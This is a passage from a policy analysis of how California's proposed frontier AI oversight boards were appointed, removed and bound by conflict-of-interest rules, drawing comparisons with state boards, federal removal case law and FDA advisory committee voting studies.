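Senate confirmation would have been a limited check, because a California governor's appointees usually start work at once and the Senate has a year to confirm them. The board was due to start on January 1, 2026, and the agency's first regulations were due a year later, so the governor's appointees could have voted on the first thresholds before the Senate decided whether to confirm them.

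The governor would also have appointed the executive officer, again subject to Senate confirmation, and could have dismissed that officer at any time. The text passed by the California Legislature made the officer the board's "administrative head," responsible for whatever the board needed to do its job. Someone who prepares the agenda and briefs the members can influence their votes, but the members could not have hired or fired the officer. The members of the California Coastal Commission, by contrast, choose their own director, and they voted seven to five to dismiss one in 2016. SB 1047 provided only that the governor "may" appoint the officer, so a governor who wanted a weak board could have left the post empty.

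Members could have served for up to eight consecutive years, but whoever appointed them could have dismissed them at any time. The Senate had no say in dismissals. Because the governor could appoint and dismiss five members, a determined governor could have controlled the board. In the earlier example, the board would have rejected any threshold below 10^25.4 operations. A governor who wanted 10^25.2 could have replaced reluctant appointees with people who agreed, and those five votes would have approved it even if the legislature's four appointees all objected. A governor who wanted no change could have dismissed all five and left their seats empty, which would probably have denied the board a quorum and kept the old threshold in force.

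The governor also appoints the secretary of Government Operations, whose agency would have drafted the rules, and can dismiss the secretary at will. One official would have controlled both the agency and a majority of the board meant to check it. The board could still have stopped agency staff who went further than the governor realized, and firing several experts in public would have hurt the governor politically. But the board would have been a poor safeguard against a governor who had already decided what the rules should be.

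Governor Newsom's successor takes office in January 2027, within days of the deadline for the first regulations, and could have replaced all five members immediately.

### Serving at pleasure without taking instructions

A member who can be dismissed at any time can still obey SB 1047's rule against taking instructions, if the rule is read literally. If the governor's office asks for a "no" vote, the member can vote yes and accept dismissal. The rule applied only to members, and nothing in the bill prohibited the governor from asking.

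The rule also did little about unspoken pressure. A member who knows what the governor wants and hopes to stay on the board can go along without being instructed. The bill's separate ban on outside influence seems to cover this, but a violation would have been very hard to prove. The bill set no specific penalty for breaking either rule. The appointing authority was the official best placed to punish a member for taking instructions, but might also have been the one who gave them.

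Suppose a member values keeping the seat at 10 units and considers voting against their own judgment as bad as losing 3. The member will vote honestly if doing so brings a 20% chance of dismissal, an expected loss of 2 units, but will give in if the chance is 40%, which raises the expected loss to 4. The governor would not have to dismiss members often to influence votes, because one well-publicized dismissal could make the others think their own risk is higher. But SB 1047 provided no salary, so members with good jobs elsewhere might have valued their seats much less than a full-time commissioner would and found it easier to resist pressure.

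The law that set up the California Privacy Protection Agency contains the same two provisions, so legislators evidently believed the two were compatible. The provisions can work together as long as the appointing authority shows restraint.

### Shared appointments in 2026

In 2026, the advocacy group Encode objected to SB 813 over how members would be nominated. It cited the state law on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, as a model for giving legislative leaders "a meaningful share" of the appointments. In SB 1047's version of the consortium planning that cluster, legislative leaders would have chosen six of the 14 members, or 43%. McNerney's amendment to SB 813 gave them two of seven, or 29%.

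The amended text in the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection let the Speaker appoint the civil society member and the Senate Rules Committee appoint the workers' member. The governor kept the power to appoint the academic, the accountant and both business members. Companies would therefore have lobbied the governor for a sympathetic appointee, while unions and consumer groups lobbied legislative leaders. Dividing the appointments might have given the commission more independent members than if one official had picked them all, but the governor's four appointees could still have outvoted the other three.

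The governor also appoints four of the seven members of AB 1709's e-Safety Advisory Commission, but legislative leaders appoint only two of the other three, and the attorney general appoints the last. That appointee is independent of both the governor and the legislature because California voters elect the attorney general separately. The statute reproduced by GovBuddy also lets the members choose their own chair, so the governor cannot demote the chair for speaking out. But whoever appointed a member can dismiss that member at any time.

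| Power | SB 1047 board, August 2024 | SB 813 commission, July 2026 | AB 1709 commission, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's share of seats | 5 of 9 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Confirmation | Senate confirms the governor's five | None | None |
| Length of service | Up to eight consecutive years | Four-year terms, renewable | Up to eight consecutive years |
| Early removal | At the appointing authority's pleasure | No provision | At the appointing authority's pleasure |
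| Leadership | Governor may choose an executive officer | Not specified | Members choose the chair and vice chair |

The four-year terms in SB 813 may have mattered more than the two seats Encode won. Under California law, whoever appoints an official can remove them at will if no law sets the length of the term. With fixed terms, a governor who disliked a commissioner's vote would probably have had to wait for the commissioner's term to end.

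### Legislative appointees and the California constitution

A legislature that appoints and can dismiss members of an executive body might end up carrying out the laws it writes. California's leading case on this involved the Marine Forests Society, a nonprofit that had placed used tires, plastic jugs and concrete blocks on the seabed off Newport Harbor, hoping to grow seaweed and shellfish on them. In 1997 the Coastal Commission denied it a permit and started enforcement proceedings.

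The society sued. It argued that because the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee appointed eight of the commission's 12 voting members and could dismiss them at will, the commission was a legislative body and had no authority to grant permits or order anyone to stop work. Two lower courts agreed. In 2003, while the case was pending, legislators gave those eight members fixed four-year terms. The governor's four appointees kept their two-year terms, and the governor could still dismiss them at will.

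In *Marine Forests Society v. California Coastal Commission* (2005), the Supreme Court of California upheld the amended law. The court traced legislative appointments back to the state's first constitution of 1849, and found that California, unlike the federal government, had never treated appointment as a purely executive power. But it said legislators may not fill posts at the core of the governor's own work, such as that of a confidential aide, or keep so much control over an appointee that the appointee cannot act independently.

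The fixed terms helped the commission pass this test, as did the detailed standards the law required members to apply and the right of anyone affected to challenge a decision in court. The justices also saw a benefit in dividing the appointments among three authorities, because a single official hostile to coastal protection could not fill the commission with like-minded members.

The justices did not decide whether the pre-2003 system had been constitutional, although they thought it raised "a much more serious separation of powers question." Outside groups offered evidence that a legislative leader had removed a commissioner in the 1980s over the commissioner's position on a pending matter. The justices declined to consider this evidence because it could not affect the result.

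SB 1047 would have revived that question, because its four legislative appointees could have been removed at will. The bill would probably have survived a challenge. Those four were a minority of the board, whereas legislative appointees held two-thirds of the votes on the Coastal Commission. The board would also have approved general rules, which is closer to making law than the Commission's decision on whether one nonprofit could leave tires on the seabed. Legislators could have removed the doubt by giving the four fixed terms, as they did for the Commission's legislative appointees in 2003.

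A successful challenge might not have undone the board's past approvals. The justices in *Marine Forests* held that the commission's earlier decisions stood even if its members' appointments had been flawed, because otherwise one lawsuit could put thousands of permits in doubt. AB 1709 raises less of a problem because its commission only gives advice, so its members do not carry out the law.

### The federal rule since June 2026

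The US Supreme Court has moved toward allowing removal at will. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress had allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Trump cited none of these grounds and told them their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

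On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority held that commissioners who write binding rules, investigate companies and sue them are using the president's executive power, so the president must be able to dismiss them. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected these commissioners from dismissal. More than two dozen federal agencies had similar protections, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

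The majority argued mainly that voters can hold a president accountable for bad decisions, but not a commissioner whom the president cannot fire. It added that officials freed from the president's control often become more dependent on Congress instead of becoming neutral experts. Slaughter had argued that Congress could reasonably protect some officials from removal and that Congress had relied on the old decision for decades. The majority replied that this reasoning would let Congress put almost any department beyond the president's control.

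The Constitution does not mention a general power to remove officials. The Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* inferred one from the structure of the presidency and the practice of the first Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* explains. The justices left open whether the same rule covers the Federal Reserve. In a separate ruling the same day, they let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in office for now.

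*Slaughter* concerns the president's powers and does not stop a state from protecting its own officials from removal. A state frontier AI board could therefore be more independent than a federal one. If Congress created a commission to write binding rules for frontier models, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will, whatever terms the statute set.

### A workplace safety board and the heat rule

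California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board has seven members and adopts the state's workplace safety rules. In March 2024, the night before the board was to vote on a rule to protect indoor workers from extreme heat, Governor Newsom's Department of Finance withdrew its required approval, according to KFF Health News' *Move to Protect California’s Indoor Workers From Heat Upended by Cost Questions*. Officials said the rule would cost state prisons billions of dollars more than the safety agency had estimated, but refused to release their figures.

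The members unanimously passed the rule anyway. CalMatters (2024) described the vote as largely symbolic, while the farming publication Agri-Pulse called it potentially unlawful. Laura Stock, a workplace safety expert at the University of California, Berkeley, who had been on the board since 2012, called the administration's move "completely outrageous." The chair, Dave Thomas, who led a construction union, complained that the administration had set the board up.

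In early June an official from the governor's office phoned Stock to say she was off the board, effective immediately. Stock told CalMatters the only reason given was that the governor wanted "to move in a different direction." Newsom also demoted Thomas and made another member chair. A spokesperson declined to tell KQED why.

Thomas kept a seat on the board because his term had not expired, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report*. Stock's term had expired a year earlier, and she had stayed on, as many California board members do. This difference apparently explains why the two fared differently after criticizing the same decision. Under the statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the chair serves at the governor's pleasure, but ordinary members have four-year terms. Two other members' terms had also expired by the time of the shake-up, so three of the seven members lacked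 the protection of a current term. A governor who delays reappointments can turn a fixed term into something close to service at pleasure.

Members hold office until a successor takes over, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 141*, yet Newsom had named no successor when Stock had to leave. A court might have addressed this conflict, but nobody seems to have sued.

On June 20 the remaining members unanimously approved an amended rule that exempted state prisons and local jails, and it took effect on July 23 (CalMatters, 2024). The removals probably did not decide that vote, because the exemption had already met the administration's main objection. The removals' effect on later votes is harder to judge. Lorena Gonzalez, the head of the state's labor federation, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that she hoped Stock's removal was "not retribution."

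### Dismissing a whole committee

A term gives a member little protection if an official can end it early. Members of the federal vaccine advisory committee, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should get which vaccines, serve overlapping terms of up to four years. On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Kennedy cut short the terms of all 17 members.

Kennedy's reasons were that persistent conflicts of interest had damaged public trust in vaccines and that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028. But overlapping terms are meant to cause that delay, so that a new administration cannot replace everyone at once.

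The evidence for the first reason is weak. In August 2025, the health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that the share of committee members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The study relied on members' own declarations, so it could have missed unreported ties. Still, conflicts had become much rarer by the time Kennedy cited them. An official worried about one or two members could also have removed only those members.

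Kennedy named eight replacements within two days and added more later. In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for every baby. The March 2026 ruling that the new committee was unbalanced concerned only Kennedy's appointees and did not reinstate the dismissed members.

In 2017, under President Trump, the Environmental Protection Agency declined to reappoint many of its science advisers, and in October its administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred anyone receiving an agency research grant from serving on its advisory committees. Pruitt argued that the grants compromised advisers' independence, and said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years. The ban did not cover people who worked for regulated companies. In 2020 a federal appeals court found that the agency had not adequately explained why it was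 abandoning the government's longstanding view that grant recipients could serve, and the agency dropped the policy.

In March 2021 President Biden's administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed all the members of two of these committees, more than 40 people, saying that the previous administration had politicized them. Some of the dismissed advisers sued, complaining that the new committees had no members from industry, but a federal judge refused in 2022 to block the committees' work. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed everyone on the same two committees, also saying that its predecessor had politicized them.

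The advice changed along with the membership. In 2019 most of the agency's clean-air advisers favored keeping the annual limit on fine soot at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. In 2022 a committee with mostly new members agreed that this limit was too weak, and most members favored 8 to 10. Researchers had published new evidence in the meantime, so the turnover may explain only part of the difference. But outsiders can't easily tell how much, which is a serious problem for a body whose value depends on people trusting its science.

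After one administration dismisses a whole committee, the next can dismiss the replacements and say it is repairing the damage. The same could happen to a frontier AI board whose members could all be removed at will, with thresholds rising and falling after each election. Developers plan large training runs well ahead and would find it hard to prepare for rules that might not last.

### Rules that require party balance

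A legislature can also limit whom the appointing authority can choose. Federal law, for example, allows no more than three of the five Federal Trade Commissioners to be members of the same party. Skeptics long suspected that presidents got around such rules by appointing friendly members of the other party, such as a conservative Democrat under a Republican president.

In *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), the legal scholars Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel studied more than 500 appointees to 23 federal agencies under six presidents, estimating each appointee's ideology from campaign contributions. They found that party-balance rules made these agencies more ideologically diverse, and that the effect had grown over time. Their explanation is that liberals and conservatives have sorted into separate parties, so a Republican president can no longer find many Democrats who think like Republicans.

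Campaign contributions are an imperfect measure, because many people never give money and those who do may have other motives. Part of the effect may also arise because presidents have often accepted suggestions from the other party's Senate leaders. Still, the finding is good evidence that a rule about who may hold a seat can constrain even an unwilling appointing official.

None of the California bills required party balance, which would have suited frontier AI poorly because each party is divided over how strictly to regulate it. But SB 1047's reserved seats worked much like a party-balance requirement, and Feinstein and Hemel's explanation suggests that such seats constrain the governor only if members of the group mostly agree with one another. The open-source community includes people who want almost no rules for open weights and people who think some models are too dangerous to release,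 so a governor could probably have found an open-source member who shared the administration's view on nearly any threshold. The industry seat had the same weakness, since frontier developers disagreed about SB 1047 itself.

Party-balance rules also restrict only appointments. After Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya, the Federal Trade Commission had only Republican members. The law limits each party to three of the five seats, but it does not require the president to fill empty seats with members of the other party, or to fill them at all.

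### How long a term should last

The case for letting a governor dismiss members at will is stronger for AI than for many other subjects. Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly, so a member appointed for deep technical experience may no longer be current in three years. A member might also stop attending or favor a former employer. Voters who elect a governor to tighten or loosen AI rules could reasonably resent waiting years for the board to change.

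Under SB 1047, the governor could still have responded to voters without being able to remove board members at will, because the agency that drafted the rules answered to the governor. An approving board with fixed terms could have delayed a new governor's changes but could not have adopted a policy of its own. If members had served at the governor's pleasure, the board would have lost even that power to delay, leaving little reason to have one.

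Staggered terms would be a reasonable compromise. If the governor's five appointees served five-year terms, with one expiring each year, a governor would fill four of the five seats in a four-year term and would need at least one vote from someone else's appointee to pass a rule. A governor who won reelection would have appointed all five by the fifth year. The legislature's four appointees should also have fixed terms, and the constitutional argument is stronger for them. Nine people served as Speaker between 1990 and 2005, so appointees who depended on the Speaker's approval could have answered to a new Speaker every couple of years.

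The law would still need to let the appointing authority remove a member for listed causes, such as repeated absence, a forbidden financial interest or taking a job with a developer. It should also require the authority to state the cause in writing, so that a court could check it. Stock's case suggests that members should also leave within a few months of the end of their term unless the appointing authority renews it. Otherwise a governor can keep them on indefinitely and dismiss them when they become inconvenient.

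Fixed terms would do the most harm in an emergency. If a new kind of model proved dangerous well below the threshold and the board refused to lower the threshold, the governor could not replace the members in time. Legislators could change the threshold themselves, but a California bill normally needs a two-thirds vote in each house to take effect at once. A safer design might let the agency lower the threshold for six months without the board's consent. The change would then lapse unless the board approved it. This would let the governor act quickly without firing anyone.

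## Conflicts of interest: what members may own, earn and vote on

A law that lets a governor remove a board member for holding a forbidden financial interest has to specify which interests are forbidden. SB 1047 did this in a single sentence that was hard to reconcile with the seat the bill reserved for the AI industry.

### Money, jobs, loyalties and opinions

A board member's independence can suffer in four ways. The member may have a financial interest, such as shares in a developer, that gains or loses value with the board's decision. The member may hold an incompatible job, paid or unpaid, whose duties clash with the board's. For example, a volunteer director of an open-source foundation may owe the foundation loyalty on a rule the board is voting on. The member may represent a constituency, such as a union's members, and have a duty to it. Or the member may arrive with a settled opinion,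 such as the view that nobody should publish the weights of a powerful model.

Ethics laws deal mostly with money, which officials can measure and members can give up. Members can't give up their opinions as they can sell shares, and an expert with no opinions about frontier AI would not be much use on a board. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which takes advice from more than 30 expert committees, can remove a committee member for bias only if it "interferes with the ability to render objective advice," under the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 C.F.R. Subpart E*).

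Governments differ on how to treat a member's duty to a constituency. On the FDA's policy committees, members who represent labor, industry, consumers or agriculture can vote, and the agency treats the financial interests of the group they represent as irrelevant to their work. California takes the opposite approach with the local commissions that decide city boundaries. Government Code section 56331.4 requires members appointed on behalf of local governments to represent the public as a whole, although it doesn't require anyone to abstain. SB 1047 was stricter than either, because it required every member to be independent and also banned conflicting financial interests.

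### SB 1047's three conditions

The California Legislature's final text set three conditions for all nine members. The first barred outside influence and instructions. The second barred any action or occupation, "whether gainful or not," that was incompatible with a member's duties. The third barred a financial interest in "an entity that is subject to regulation by the board," at appointment and during the term.

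The second condition did not specify which jobs were incompatible. Running a frontier developer's safety team would almost certainly be incompatible, but it is less clear whether serving unpaid on the board of an open-source foundation that lobbies the agency would be.

The third condition set no minimum amount, so a single share would disqualify someone. It applied to membership itself, so a member could not keep the share and abstain from decisions that affected it. But a nominee could sell a large holding the day before appointment, and a member could accept a job at the same company the day after leaving.

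The ban also didn't mention relatives. By contrast, California's *Harbors and Navigation Code section 1158*, which covers the board that licenses ship pilots in San Francisco Bay, counts the financial interests of a member's immediate family. The omission may have mattered less for spouses, because the state's community property law often gives one spouse a half share in what the other earns during the marriage.

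### Where the wording came from

The first two conditions come almost word for word from Article 52 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). It says that members of national data protection authorities "shall neither seek nor take instructions from anybody." California borrowed the wording for its privacy agency in *Civil Code section 1798.199.15*, changing "anybody" to "another." SB 1047 in 2024 and AB 1700, a 2026 bill to create an e-Safety Commission, also used "another."

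| Rule for members | EU, Article 52 | California privacy agency | SB 1047 | AB 1700, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside influence or instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No incompatible occupation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No financial interest in a regulated entity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right to see whatever the agency gives the chair | No | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on work after leaving | No | Yes | No | No |

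SB 1047 added a ban on financial interests but left out two useful rules. One, a right to information, would have helped an open-source member who suspected that the agency favored closed developers. The other, limits on later work, would have discouraged members from voting with their next job in mind.

California also left out the protection from dismissal that makes the European wording effective. Under Article 53 of the same regulation, a government may dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the office. A European official who refuses instructions can therefore expect to keep the job, whereas members of SB 1047's board could have been dismissed without cause.

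AB 1700 copied all three of SB 1047's conditions, but it had no industry seat that they could conflict with. Its nine members would have been mostly academics and experts, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 1700* (2026). The bill went back to committee on March 23, according to CalMatters' *AB 1700* (2026), and legislators created the commission through AB 1709 instead. That law contains none of the three conditions. The text reproduced by GovBuddy places members only under the state's general ethics law. This is reasonable because the commission does not regulate anyone.

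### Who could have filled the industry seat

SB 1047's ban applied to entities "subject to regulation by the board." The board could only have approved or refused another agency's rules, so it would not have regulated anyone in the usual sense.

Read literally, the ban therefore covered nobody, and the chief executive of a frontier developer could have joined the board and kept all their shares. Judges generally avoid readings that leave part of a law with no effect, so they would probably have rejected this one. The phrase would have fitted the June 2024 version better, because the board in that version was to supervise the division that regulated developers.

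The more natural reading is that the ban covered anyone bound by rules the board had to approve, meaning developers of covered models and their auditors. A broader reading would add cloud companies, because the board's thresholds would have determined which customers they had to check.

On the natural reading, the governor could have filled the seat with a chip designer, the founder of a small AI company or a former frontier developer who had sold their shares, since each could belong to the industry without a stake in a regulated company. The bill therefore did not contradict itself, but it excluded the part of the industry it was meant to regulate from the industry's seat.

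The ban was meant to keep members disinterested, but it would also have created a conflict of interest in the board's main job. Suppose the industry member works for a company that spent $200 million training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The law doesn't cover that model at the original threshold of 10^26. The agency then proposes lowering the threshold to 2.5 × 10^25. If the board approves the change, the company becomes a regulated developer, and the member must give up either the job or the seat. Voting no could let the member keep both, so the ban would have given them a strong personal reason to oppose the lower threshold.

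Legislators could have fixed this in two ways. One was to exempt the industry member from the conflict rule, as the law on ship pilots does by applying its rule to the board's staff and "public members" but not to members from the trade. SB 1047 would then also have needed to drop the requirement that the industry member be free of outside influence. The other was to reserve the seat for someone with recent experience at a frontier developer but no remaining stake in one. That would have better suited the rest of the bill, which called for knowledge of the industry without loyalty to it.

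### California's general ethics laws

SB 1047's ban would have applied on top of two older laws that cover most state officials. The first is the Political Reform Act, which voters passed in 1974. According to the California Law Revision Commission's *Open Government Laws* (2026), the act bars officials from making or trying to influence a government decision if they know, or have reason to know, that they have a financial interest in it. The act applies to one decision at a time, so an official can keep shares in a company and stay out of the votes that affect those shares.

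The act defines a financial interest in far more detail than SB 1047 does. The definition includes an investment of $2,000 or more, income of $500 or more from one source in the year before the decision, and any business that employs the official. The decision must also have a foreseeable and material effect on that interest that differs from its effect on the public generally. Shares held through a diversified mutual fund don't count.

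If a law requires a board to include a representative of a particular industry, the Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the act, lets that member vote on matters that affect the industry. This exception might have let a developer's employee vote on general thresholds. But SB 1047 did not designate the industry member as a representative of the industry, and its ban on outside influence suggests that the member was not one, so it is doubtful that the exception would have applied.

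The second law, Government Code section 1090, bars officials from having a financial interest in any contract that they or their board make. If the board has the power to sign the contract, the courts presume that every member took part, so abstaining usually isn't enough. Anyone who signed the contract except the interested official can have it canceled. An official who willfully breaks the rule can go to prison and be banned for life from holding state office.

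Section 1090 covers contracts, not votes to approve regulations, so it would have applied to SB 1047's board only when the board bought something, such as a study of dangerous capabilities from an outside testing company. If a member had owned 10% of that company, the contract could have been voided.

Section 1090's exception for minimal interests suits AI badly because it uses a percentage test written for ordinary companies, and some AI companies are extremely valuable. An official's interest counts as minimal if they own less than 3% of a corporation's shares and receive no more than 5% of their annual income from its dividends and no more than 5% from its other payments. A former employee with 1% of an AI company worth $100 billion owns shares worth $1 billion, yet section 1090 treats that interest as minimal if the company pays no dividends. The Political Reform Act would still keep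 the former employee out of the decision.

### Five hard cases

The table applies SB 1047's ban, on its natural reading, and the Political Reform Act to five people the governor might have considered.

| Candidate | SB 1047's ban | Political Reform Act |
|---|---|---|
| Current employee of a frontier developer | Barred | Could serve, but would have to stay out of most votes unless the exception for representatives applied |
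| Former employee who still owns shares | Barred until they sell | Could serve, but would have to stay out of votes that materially affect the shares |
| Investor in an index fund that owns developers' shares | Unclear | Could vote |
| Start-up founder who buys access to a developer's model | Probably eligible | Would have to stay out of votes that materially affect the start-up |
| Academic whose university lab uses donated computing | Probably eligible | Could usually vote |

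A current employee is the easiest case, because a salary is a financial interest under any ordinary definition. Most frontier developers also pay staff partly in shares.

Former employees are probably the most useful candidates for the industry seat and the ones the ban would cost the most. Someone who sold $5 million of shares bought for almost nothing could owe more than $1.5 million in federal and state taxes, in return for an unpaid seat that the governor could take away at any time. Shares in a private company may also be hard to sell. The ban would therefore have favored people who left before their shares were worth much, or who never worked at a leading developer.

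A ban on financial interests needs a minimum because many people own shares in AI developers through index funds. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all train large models, and most broad American stock funds own all three. A member with $200,000 in a fund that holds 5% of its money in Alphabet has an indirect stake of $10,000. A judge could decide that the member has an interest only in the fund, but the bill didn't say so, and a strict reading would disqualify almost anyone with retirement savings.

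The founder has no stake in the developer but depends on its prices and on continued access to its model. If a costly audit rule makes the developer raise prices, the founder pays more. The relationship is closer if the developer gives the founder's start-up free credits or invests in it. Even then, SB 1047's ban might not apply, because it covered a member's interest in the developer, not the developer's interest in a member's company.

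The academic's position is harder to judge. The developer gives the computing power to the university, so the academic doesn't own or earn anything from it, but their research might stop without it. A gift worth $2 million a year could influence someone much more than $10,000 in an index fund. The only part of SB 1047 that might have covered this was the vague ban on "indirect external influence."

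### What votes on new drugs show

The best evidence on whether money affects members' votes comes from the FDA's drug committees, whose outside experts vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe and effective. The votes are advisory, but the FDA usually follows them, according to *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019).

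*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict. Members withdrew over a conflict in only about 1% of cases.

The researchers could analyze votes on specific drugs at 76 meetings. They compared members with and without conflicts at the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes, in which members did not differ. Members with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely as their colleagues to vote for the drug, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.17. Strangely, the effect came from ties to competitors, for which the figure was 1.20. For ties to the drug's own maker it was 0.74, but this is very weak evidence because only 11 meetings were usable and the interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39.

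It is odd that a tie to a competitor would make someone favor the drug under review. Lurie and colleagues suggested that people who work with any drug company may be friendlier to the whole industry. They also thought the FDA might have screened out the worst conflicts involving the drugs' own makers.

To see whether the conflicts had changed any results, Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without those of anyone who had a conflict. The margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at eight, and it stayed the same at four. The majority never changed sides. The researchers mistakenly described their 1.10 figure as a 10% greater likelihood that a meeting would favor the drug, when the calculation was about individual votes.

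A small average effect can still matter in a close vote. In 2005, after the study period, a committee considered three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

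The study also relied on what members declared, and it could not control for factors such as a forceful chair or press coverage. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, but the team published results that weakened its case as well as results that helped it.

A much larger study, Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), found a clearer pattern in 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting for a drug were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to its maker as for members with no ties. A result this strong would appear by chance about 3% of the time if there were no real link. For members with ties to both the maker and its competitors, the odds were 1.16 times as high, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

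The type of tie mattered even more. Members who had served on an advisory board only for the drug's maker had 4.97 times the odds of favoring it. If a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting for the drug, an odds ratio of 1.49 raises that chance to about 60%, and a ratio of 4.97 raises it to about 83%. If the starting chance is 70%, it rises to about 78% and 92%, respectively.

These results don't prove that the money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite experts onto its advisory board because they already like its drug. Ties may also go with expertise, as *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out, so some members with ties may have understood the drug better. An earlier study, which the FDA commissioned in 2009, showed no statistically significant link between ties and votes, according to the Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in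 FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), but that study used less data.

Pham-Kanter's findings suggest that legislators should worry more about a large tie to one developer than about small holdings in all of them. That favors exempting index-fund investors and excluding former employees who keep their shares. The comparison with drug committees is imperfect, because those committees usually vote on one company's product, which competitors may want to fail, while SB 1047's board would have voted on rules for the whole industry. Ties to several rival developers might cancel out in a vote on limiting the release of model weights, but not in a vote on an audit rule that costs all of them money.

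### Industry members who cannot vote

In 1997, Congress required industry representatives on some new FDA committees, and the agency then chose to add nonvoting representatives to its existing drug and biologics committees, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committees*. Industry organizations jointly select one person for each committee, and the FDA commissioner chooses if they can't agree within 60 days.

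The rules for these members, in the copy published by FindLaw, are more practical than anything in SB 1047. Members speak for the whole industry, not one company. If a matter affects their employer, they must tell the committee. They may stay in the room, but they may discuss the matter only in general terms, not their company's position. They can vote on procedure, such as the date of the next meeting. They may see trade secrets only if the government has appointed them as special government employees, which makes them subject to more ethics rules.

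The federal government has also tried the opposite approach with an FDA committee on radiation from electronic products. The agency exempts all the committee's members from its conflict rules for special government employees. They come from industry, government and the public, and *21 CFR § 14.125* (2013) requires at least three people from each group for a quorum. The FDA commissioner must consult the committee before proposing a standard, but it can't block one, whereas SB 1047's board would have had that power.

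In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official committee members where the law allowed. Commissioner Martin Makary said their membership represented "a cozy relationship." The policy has exceptions for seats that Congress requires and for rare expertise that only a company employee has. Company employees can still attend meetings and present their views.

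Few observers expected the change to do much. Genevieve Kanter, who published the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter, told BioSpace that industry representatives already had no vote and that the scientific members' ties were the harder problem (*Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*). She added that industry representatives can warn a committee about practical problems, such as manufacturing and supply, that the company whose drug is under review may not get a chance to raise.

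A nonvoting seat would have solved SB 1047's eligibility problem. A developer's current employee could have used it to explain what a proposed threshold or audit would involve, and the other members would have known whose interests the employee had in mind.

### Disclosure, recusal and later jobs

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt and the weakest. In 2002 the FDA began asking committee members at meetings on specific products to reveal the type and value of their conflicts. Lurie and colleagues found that nearly all complied, but the rates of conflict and recusal hardly changed. The new policy did not require members to name competitors they had ties to, and the share who did so fell from 54% to 1%.

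Ordinary disclosure forms can miss money that reaches a member through an organization. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of these meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. The representatives often did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting, and even when they did, the public had no official way to learn who funded the group.

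An open-source seat has the same weakness, as Mozilla's reliance on Google's payments shows. A frontier AI board should therefore require members to disclose who funds their employers and research, including through donated computing power. Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common these funding ties are but did not test whether they changed anyone's vote.

Recusal works better for the FDA than it would for a frontier AI board. An FDA drug committee considers different products at different meetings, so a member can sit out one meeting and take part in the next. SB 1047's board would have voted on rules that applied to every covered developer. An employee of one of those developers would have had to withdraw from nearly all of the board's work, unless the law used a lenient test like the one for fishery councils.

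Recusals can also change the result. If the industry and open-source members both recuse themselves, seven of the nine members remain. Four votes are then enough to approve a rule if the law requires a majority of those voting. If it requires a majority of all nine seats, five of the seven must agree, so the two recusals have the same effect as "no" votes. SB 1047 didn't specify which majority was required. A legislature that relies on recusal should require a majority of only the members who are free to vote.

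Making members sell their shares removes that financial interest, but they may still favor a company they hope to work for later. For one year after leaving California's privacy agency, members may not work for a business that faced an enforcement action during their service or the five years before it. For two years, they may not accept payment to represent anyone before the agency. SB 1047 had neither rule. The Political Reform Act would have stopped former members from lobbying the board for pay for a year, but a member could have approved a lenient audit rule and joined a developer's engineering team days later.

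Copying the privacy agency's employment rule would not have helped much, because it depends on an enforcement action and the attorney general might not have sued any frontier developer for years. A better version would cover every company subject to rules the board had approved. This would be a heavy burden on engineers, who have only a handful of leading developers to work for and might refuse an unpaid seat that kept them out of their field for a year. Paying members, or shortening the restriction to six months for those who serve only briefly, would make the rule easier to accept.

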